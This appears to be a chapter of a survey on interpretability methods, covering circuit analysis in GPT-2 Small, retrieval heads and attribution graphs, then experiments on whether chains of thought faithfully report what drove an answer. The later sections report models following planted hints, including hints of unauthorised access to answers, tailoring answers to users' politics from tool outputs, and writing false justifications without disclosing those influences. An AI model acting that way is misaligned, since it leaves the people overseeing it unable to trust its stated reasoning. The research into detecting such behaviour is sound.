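Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such experiments in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task is to identify the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Their study became a model for later circuit analyses, and researchers still use the task as a test bed. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the same task, probably because it requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

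Wang and colleagues took the activations for their ablations and patches from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Averaging activations over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which is needed to predict the correct name.

An ordinary patch also affects every later head that reads the changed activation. The team therefore developed path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. They started at the output and worked backwards:

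1. **Heads that write the answer.** Patching each head's direct route to the logits picked out three heads in the later layers. From the last position, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". Their OV circuits copied names in more than 95 per cent of tests, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team called them name movers. Two other heads lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.
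2. **Heads that steer the name movers.** The team next patched the routes from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, and four heads stood out. They attend from the last position to the second "John". When the team patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These heads send two signals, the name to avoid and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.
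3. **Heads that detect the repetition.** The position signal came from four heads active at the second "John". Two attend straight to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token after it with the help of previous-token heads. Altering the position information in these heads' output had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the four steering heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8 per cent.

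GPT-2 Small therefore detects the repeated name, reduces attention to it, and copies the other name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

If this account is right, the model should make more mistakes when the text repeats both names. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

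They did not work out what the feed-forward blocks contribute. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task with all of them removed. The account of the 26 heads therefore covers only how attention moves the names.

### Backup heads and the limits of ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The team identified eight of these backup name movers. Before the removal, four had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names or mainly to "John". The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

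A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Kadem and Zheng describe importance in such cases as a product of interactions between components, not a property of one head. Path patching partly avoids this problem. It found the name movers despite their backups because it measured their direct effect on the logits without letting other heads' outputs change in response. Freezing attention patterns, as Kamath and colleagues did in the Aunt Sally experiment, helps for a similar reason. Unlike ablation, neither technique shows how the otherwise unchanged model would behave without the component.

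Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for a finished circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and K any set of heads in the circuit.

| Test | What the researchers compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) with F(M) | The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference |
| Completeness | F(C without K) with F(M without K) | Similar for random sets and whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found a gap of 3.09 |
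| Minimality | The circuit with and without each head, after removing some others | Every head changes the result by at least 1 per cent of F(M) |

The gap of 3.09 is nearly as large as the model's full logit difference, so the circuit leaves out components that can do most of the task when certain heads are missing. The faithfulness score did not reveal this. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that oppose the answer, scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's rather than 0.46, even though simpler completeness tests were enough to show that it was incomplete. A circuit with a high faithfulness score can do the task, but it may not be the only one in the model that can.

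### Retrieval heads

Researchers can also use ablation to compare methods for choosing heads. Retrieval heads fetch information from a long prompt, and researchers look for them by hiding a short passage, the "needle", in thousands of tokens of unrelated text. The standard detector raises a head's score when its largest attention weight falls on a needle token that matches the one the model is writing. This works for heads that copy text, but it can miss heads that help in other ways. For example, if the needle says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower and the question asks who has been to Paris, a useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and help the model write "Yuki". The detector would not raise that head's score because the tokens don't match.

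Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, choose heads by what they write. Their method, LOCOS, takes the vector that a head brings from position j and measures how far it extends in the direction of the correct answer:

φⱼ = u · (αⱼ W_OV xⱼ)

Here u is the row of the output matrix W_U that gives the answer token's logit. LOCOS adds up φⱼ over the needle and subtracts the average for an equally long stretch of the other text. In the paper's illustrative example, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the logit for "Yuki". The other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3 in total, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5.

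To ablate a head, Gema and colleagues replaced its query with an average query, so that the question no longer influenced where it attended. They tested six open models on 800 new examples in which the answer did not simply repeat the needle's wording. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 heads had these effects:

| How the researchers chose the 50 heads | Overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
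| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| Standard detector | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle, minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The table's third row is a fairer comparison than the second because it differs from LOCOS only in using attention weights instead of what the head writes. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the standard detector in this model therefore comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text. In two of the six models, the attention-only version did about as well as LOCOS, and in Gemma-3-27B it did better once the team removed 20 or more heads. What a head writes is a more reliable guide overall, but attention was more informative than the comparison with the standard detector suggests.

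Removing the heads that LOCOS selects could harm the answer even if they retrieve nothing, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues checked this by removing other heads that contributed strongly to the answer, but mainly from text outside the needle, and scores stayed close to normal. Removing the LOCOS heads hardly affected arithmetic or recall of memorised facts, but it cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. Across six models and two such benchmarks, removing the LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the 12 cases.

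The team also patched heads one at a time in two models, using a clean prompt with the needle and a corrupted prompt with the needle removed or its words scrambled. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Patching may have missed some important heads because backup heads took over for them. LOCOS may also have overrated some heads, since it ignores what later layers do to a head's output. Gema and colleagues cannot tell which explanation applies, and claim only that the heads are important as a group.

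### Do circuits stay compact in larger models?

GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and many researchers expect larger models to spread each task over more components. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention layer matters more than size. The older Pythia models give every head its own keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80 per cent, which took this many ablations:

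| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction on random tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts that all models in the family know | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because an ablation in Qwen2.5 removes values shared by several query heads and so disables all of them. In the 7B model, each ablation disables seven query heads, so six ablations could disable up to 42, more than the 28 that Venkatesh removed from the larger Pythia model.

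The single ablations are also hard to interpret. In both of these Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for names and for facts was in the first layer. Removing much of that layer's attention may corrupt the input to all later layers, which would make the model fail at many tasks even if the first layer contains no circuit for facts. Venkatesh's control ablations did no harm, but they were in other layers. A better check would be to measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text after the ablation.

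The two families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and Venkatesh agrees that only matched models, trained with and without shared keys and values, could isolate the cause. Gema and colleagues' results point the other way. Qwen3-8B also uses grouped-query attention, but they altered one query head at a time, and removing the five highest-scoring heads only reduced the score from 0.401 to 0.321. Retrieval in that model appears spread across dozens of heads. Size alone does not explain the difference either, since Pythia's indirect-object circuit did not grow steadily with the model. The smallest version, with 160 million parameters, needed five ablations.

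### Attribution graphs

Because one head can have several behaviours, an attribution graph traces influence between features instead of heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one for a single prompt as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and all later ones. Putting these features in place of the original neurons gives a replacement model.
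2. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and rescaling factors, and freeze them. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the least influential nodes and group similar features by hand.

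Freezing the attention patterns makes the third step simple, because the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear:

contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

aₛ is the strength of the earlier feature and wₛₜ is the effect of one unit of it on the input to the later one. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, for example, it adds 2 to the input of a feature for saying "Austin". The contributions from all earlier nodes add up to the later feature's total input.

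Each simplification limits what the graph can explain. Without the error nodes and frozen attention patterns, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the next token was easy for the original to predict. The error nodes correct this mismatch, but nobody can interpret them. With attention patterns frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did, which QK attributions later began to explain. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes can remain.

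The corrected replacement could also match the original's output through a different mechanism, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original, often by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The check is not fully independent, because *Circuit Tracing* kept the attention patterns frozen during these tests too. It also held activations fixed across the range of layers it was changing, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

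### Capitals, rhymes and sums

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities or first identified the state. The graph contained both a direct route and a route through "Texas" features. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the intermediate step as well as the direct route.

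Features for places other than US states had to be much stronger before they changed the answer. In another experiment, the researchers turned a request for an antonym into one for a synonym by using features at six times their natural strength. These results show that the model can respond to a feature, but they are weaker evidence about how much it relies on that feature at its natural strength.

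In the rhyming case, which concerned planning, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model towards "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The same intervention at other positions did not affect the last word. In 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting a new target word at the line break made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

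The addition 36 + 59 shows how a graph can contradict a model's own explanation. One set of features estimated the sum as roughly 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column but kept the same rough estimate. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, but by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, so the account is incomplete.

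When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation was plausible but not faithful, because the graph for this longer conversation contained the same parallel routes as the earlier one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process.

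These are some of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the published cases capture only a small part of the mechanism. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure is only a rough guide to the success rate. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for producing the graphs on open models, so outside researchers can now try the method.

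### When a patch creates its own effect

Patching an entire activation inserts a vector that the model produced on a real prompt. Many newer experiments, including the lens-based swaps, change only the part of an activation along a chosen direction, which may create a vector the model would never produce. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how such partial changes can make a direction appear to carry information that the model does not use.

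A made-up activation with two entries is enough to see the problem. The first entry is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, but later layers ignore it. The second entry controls the output but is 0 on both prompts. Suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

h′ = h_corrupted + v (v · (h_clean − h_corrupted)) = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the output by switching on the second entry, which neither prompt uses. Copying the whole clean activation, (1, 0), would not have changed the output. A researcher who sees the output change after the patch may wrongly conclude that the model stores the information along v.

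Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They recommended splitting a direction into the part that doesn't affect the output of later weights and the part that does, then patching along only the second part. In the example, that part is (0, 1). The two activations don't differ along it, so patching along it has no effect.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this test also rejects good explanations. Networks often spread a concept over several directions, and later layers may not use some of them, so a direction can have an unused part and still describe how the model works. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they thought the examples were valuable to the field.

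The reply is a good reason not to dismiss a direction merely because part of it is inactive, but a successful patch is still not enough evidence on its own. The case is stronger if patching the whole activation also has an effect and the direction still works on prompts the researcher did not use to find it. The first check can miss a real direction, because a backup component can cancel the effect of patching the whole activation.

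## Experiments on written reasoning

Researchers can intervene on a model's text as well as on its activations. They can add something to the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, or edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments need only black-box access.

### The hint test

The most common experiment uses a planted cue, or hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". It has four steps:

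1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those 200 texts mention the hint. The mention rate is 50 / 200, or 25 per cent. The other 800 questions don't count, because the hint did not visibly change the answer. In the 150 cases without a mention, the text argues for C but omits the reason the model probably chose it. We can't be certain of the reason, because models sometimes change their answers from one attempt to the next. If 20 of the 200 switches happened by chance and none of those texts mentioned the hint, the rate among the rest would be 50 / 180, or about 28 per cent.

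Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before companies released reasoning models. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

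Reasoning models did somewhat better, but still usually omitted the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Some hints included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41 per cent of the time, whereas R1 mentioned them only 19 per cent of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

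Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting a model that relied more on its chain of thought to disclose more in it. Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Many of the chains of thought instead gave false arguments for the wrong answer.

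The low rates may partly reflect the tasks, since a model can follow a hint to option C without needing a chain of thought. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and suggests that leaving out the real reasons may be harder when a task requires written steps.

### Why mention rates vary between studies

Acknowledgement rates were much higher in later tests of other models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam questions with six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 per cent of them. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted the rate poorly, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

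R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 per cent with one classifier and 98.9 with another, which moved it from seventh to first among the 12 models. Percentages and rankings therefore cannot safely be compared across studies that use different judges.

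The rate of acknowledgement also varied with the type of hint. The judge found an acknowledgement in only 35.5 per cent of cases when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before, 53.9 per cent when the answer was attributed to a professor, and 79.4 per cent when it had supposedly been taken from a database without authorisation. The last figure is far above the 19 per cent that Anthropic found for R1 on similar hints, but Young worded the hint as an instruction to use the information, whereas Anthropic left that decision to the model.

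A model may mention a hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer. Using a list of keywords for each hint, Young estimated that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A follow-up, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), sorted 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer does not |
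|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In the clearest case, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the chains of thought contained a keyword 93.0 per cent of the time and the final answers never did. Anyone who reads only the final answers would therefore miss most of the evidence that a hint had an effect.

The exact size of the gap is less certain, because a keyword is weak evidence of an acknowledgement. The list for the "previous answer" hint includes "consistent", which could easily appear in ordinary reasoning, and accidental matches are more likely in a chain of thought with thousands of tokens. A keyword search can also miss a paraphrased acknowledgement. For the professor hint, keywords appeared in 97.6 per cent of cases, but the judge found signs that the model relied on the professor in only about half. A model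 can mention a professor's opinion and then claim to have reached the same conclusion independently.

*Lie to Me* describes the gap as suppression by the models. The counts do not establish this, because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever that reasoning contains. Young later proposes that the gap is a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception, but does not test this explanation.

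### Cues that arrive through tools

In the experiments so far, the cue was part of the question. A model working as an agent also reads emails, web pages and notes through software tools, and any of these may influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, built FACE-Eval to test such cases. The cues reveal the user's preferences, such as whether they are liberal or conservative. When asked about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, for example, a model might tailor its answer to the user's politics.

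The researchers varied whether the cue appeared in the user's message or in a tool-call result that they had written into the conversation in advance. They also varied whether the cue summarized the preference explicitly or gave raw material, such as a series of emails, from which the model had to infer it. They counted only texts that stated a decision to tailor the answer, because a text can mention a preference without stating that the model acted on it.

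They also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without a stated decision:

unstated following = F × (1 − S)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and S is the share of those answers whose chain of thought states the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those state the decision, F × (1 − S) is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With this measure, a model that rarely follows the preference does not look dangerous just because S is low.

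All 15 open-weight models stated their decision to follow a cue less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. They also stated it less often for raw material than for a summary. Depending on the model, following a cue without saying so was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool cues. When Gema and colleagues instructed the models to say where each piece of information came from, this gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

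Some answers counted as omissions may have matched the user's side of a two-sided preference by chance, in which case the model had no decision to state. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue. Chance matches could still explain part of the difference between tools and messages, because answers followed the preference least often when the model had to infer it from a tool's output. Even so, hint tests that use only the user's message probably overstate how well agents report what influenced them.

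### Is an omission unfaithful?

The low mention rates started a dispute about whether a chain of thought counts as an explanation at all. Barez and colleagues argue that it does not count without further checks. They define a faithful chain of thought by three conditions:

1. The steps are sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.
2. The conclusion depends on the steps. If the model would give the same answer after someone reversed a step, that step was irrelevant.
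3. The steps disclose all the relevant causes of the conclusion, although they need not describe every internal operation.

The hint tests show failures of the third condition. Barez and colleagues also cite texts that violate the first. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. Some computation outside the written steps must have produced the 13. Another example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59.

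They consider the mistake common, estimating that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They support the continued use of chains of thought, which help people follow and check an argument, but want researchers to verify them with experiments such as activation patching.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test can't distinguish a false account of a model's reasoning from a true but incomplete one. They say a transformer spreads its computation over many components, so any readable account has to leave something out. The test, however, counts a text as unfaithful whenever it leaves out the hint's influence.

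They first repeated the test on three small models from Meta and Google, with hints from a professor, hints in metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. At least 80 per cent of the texts failed in every setting. They then ran two other tests on the failed texts. First, they replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, and 60 per cent of the time in one, so the texts in those cases had contributed to the answer. Next, they trained the model to unlearn one written step and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a chain of thought. For one of Meta's models, at least half of the texts they could test contained such a step.

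These results show that a text can affect the answer, or correspond to something in the model's weights, without mentioning the hint. Such a text may still be a poor account of why the model chose the answer. Checking whether any of these tests measures faithfulness correctly requires cases where the truth is already known.

#### faithful@k

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 answers per question and kept the n answers that had switched to the hinted option. If c of those n texts mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen texts mentions it is

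faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that none of the k texts mentions the hint. The researchers average the result over all questions. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Meta models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, extra attempts hardly raised the result for any of the three models.

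They read the rise in faithful@k for the professor hint as a sign that single texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But faithful@k rises steeply even when mentions are rare. Suppose 40 texts switched to the hinted answer and only 4 of them mention the hint. Then faithful@1 is 0.10, while faithful@16 is about 0.88. A person checking an agent's work usually has only one chain of thought to read, and in this example the chance that it mentions the hint is 10 per cent.

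Zaman and Srivastava argue that the measure does not merely pick out lucky attempts, because luck should produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the curves for metadata and black squares stayed almost flat. This argument is not convincing, because a mention rate close to zero also produces a flat curve. If one text in 1,000 mentions the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only about 1.6 per cent. The results are therefore compatible with different hints having different mention rates. They also provide little evidence about whether longer texts would help, since k counts attempts, not tokens.

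#### How much of the hint's effect passes through the text

Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can change the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt x and a chain of thought c. x_h is the prompt with the hint, and c_h is a text the model wrote after seeing the hint. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

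To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the original text. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but use the text the model wrote when given it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 originally, 0.30 with only the hint added and 0.45 with only the text replaced. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35, so the hint affects the answer more through the text than directly.

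With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the written steps didn't mention the professor. The steps therefore influenced the answer and didn't just justify one the model had already fixed. With metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

This weakens the claim that such texts have no effect on the model's answer, but it does not make them safe to rely on. A text can lead the model to choose C and still mislead its reader by not mentioning the professor who prompted the argument. Such a text meets Barez and colleagues' second condition but fails their third. The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about whether an explanation has to disclose every decisive influence. Someone who wants to know whether a model used a stolen answer key needs that disclosure.

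Zaman and Srivastava detected mentions with a language model that had a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. But when they repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, they reached the same conclusions. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and like Barez and colleagues they recommend causal tests in addition to hints.

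### Editing the steps

Other experiments edit the chain of thought. In a truncation test, researchers cut the text off after a step and ask the model to answer immediately. If a 12-step text leads to the same answer when it ends at step 4, the model didn't need the last eight steps. In an error test, they insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the final answer follows from the mistake, the model was relying on that step.

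An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the edited step or corrected the mistake. Even when the answer changes, the written reasoning may still be incomplete, because a model could rely on every step of an argument that it would never have written without a hint the text doesn't mention.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by truncating their written reasoning, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. They found that larger models depended less on their written steps on many tasks, as Xin (2026) reports in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* This would make it harder to monitor large models by reading their reasoning.

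A newer method, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), corrupts one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer drops. It puts the drops on a common scale so that researchers can compare models with different designs. Experiments with three model families found that steps beyond about the first 70 to 85 per cent of the chain of thought had little effect on the answer, or even a negative one. The last part of the chain may therefore reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

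Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when a model settles on its answer. After each written step, they applied the logit lens to the activations to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and they also checked whether the answer had appeared in the text. Across nine open models and seven problem sets, the two checks agreed on an average of 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches detected, 58.0 per cent were steps that the model wrote after the internal signal had stabilised. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

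Agreement varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On one set of logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B's internal signal and its text agreed on 91.4 per cent of steps, while on a set of planning problems Qwen2.5-32B's agreed on only 4.4 per cent. The measure is also crude. It tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one. It also counts the text as having reached the answer once the answer's wording appears, even if the model is only listing the options. The replacement test is stronger evidence that some of the later text doesn't affect the answer, though that text may still help a reader check the argument.

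### Do larger models rely more on their steps?

Most of these tests use tasks that a model might solve without writing anything down. Xin, an independent researcher, uses one that requires writing. Four letters start in four numbered boxes, and the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps. After each swap, the model writes out the contents of all four boxes. Xin then replaces one of these lines with a different arrangement and lets the model continue.

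For example, if the boxes contain A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the correct line is B, A, C, D. Suppose Xin changes it to D, A, C, B. If the next swap exchanges boxes 2 and 3, a model that relies on the edited line should write D, C, A, B. A model that ignores or repairs the edit should write B, C, A, D. The share of answers that followed the edit rose with size in all three families of open models:

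| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 18% (0.6B) | 91% (4B) | 100% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 27% (1B) | 85% (4B) | 98% (12B) |
| Llama 3 | 7% (1B) | 29% (3B) | 73% (8B) |

Some of this increase reflects ability. A model that can't keep track of swaps can't carry an error forward correctly either, and across 25 models the share that followed the edit had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy on ordinary steps. When Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edited line, that share rose to 44 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model in the table. This is still far below the largest model's share, so ability does not explain the whole trend.

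The models needed the text. Without written steps, the capable ones averaged 4.1 per cent correct on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2 per cent expected from random guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. This may reconcile the result with the earlier one. A larger model can do more without writing, so it depends less on its text for easy tasks, but when a task is too long to do internally, it uses the text more reliably than a small model does.

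The box task is unusually favourable to this conclusion. Each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one, so it can follow the edit just by reading the previous line. The prompt also includes three worked examples in the same format. Real chains of thought lack this simple structure, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for frontier models.

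### Correct answers with invalid steps

A model may depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is not a valid argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 Small on artificial arithmetic problems about quantities such as the number of animals in a marsh. For every written step, a program could check whether the text had already defined each quantity, whether the calculation used the right quantities, and whether the arithmetic was correct.

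The training problems required up to 15 operations and came with perfect solutions. On problems of this length, the models nearly always got both the answer and the steps right. On problems with 23 operations, the model answered 58.0 per cent correctly, but 31.6 per cent of those correct answers followed invalid steps. More than half of the invalid texts had no arithmetic or formatting errors and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity, so checking the arithmetic alone would not have exposed them.

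Some of these answers may have been right by luck, because the problems use arithmetic that wraps around at 23, which leaves only 23 possible answers. A program that always answered zero would get about 15 per cent right. But luck can't explain the results of training on corrupted texts. A model trained on texts with tokens shuffled at a rate of 10 per cent never wrote a valid text, yet it answered 60.1 per cent of the hardest problems correctly, about the same as the model trained on perfect solutions.

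When the researchers paired each problem with a solution to an unrelated one, the model got 82 per cent of ordinary problems right, but it did well mainly on short problems, which it could presumably solve internally. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy was only 20 per cent.

Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured validity, not faithfulness. The shuffled texts might have contained useful information in an order that the model could use and the checker could not. Even so, a human reader cannot assume that the steps justify the answer just because the answer is correct or the text is tidy. The experiment tested tiny models on one artificial task, so the 31.6 per cent figure does not show how often commercial models do this.

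### Resampling and thought anchors

Inserting an error puts words in the text that the model might never have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues avoided this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) by letting the model write its own alternatives. To measure how much one sentence matters, they proceed as follows:

1. They cut the chain of thought just before the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer, typically 100 times.
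2. They keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original one.
3. They produce another set of continuations from just after the original sentence.
4. They compare the final answers in the two sets. The more the answers differ, the more important the sentence.

For example, a model might write "Let me convert the number to binary instead" halfway through a problem. If 90 per cent of continuations that begin with this sentence reach the right answer, compared with 45 per cent of those that begin differently, the sentence matters a great deal. If the figures are 90 and 88 per cent, it matters little, perhaps because the model usually thinks of the conversion a few sentences later anyway. A truncation test could miss an important sentence of this kind, because it contains no result and its effect appears only after the model has done the conversion.

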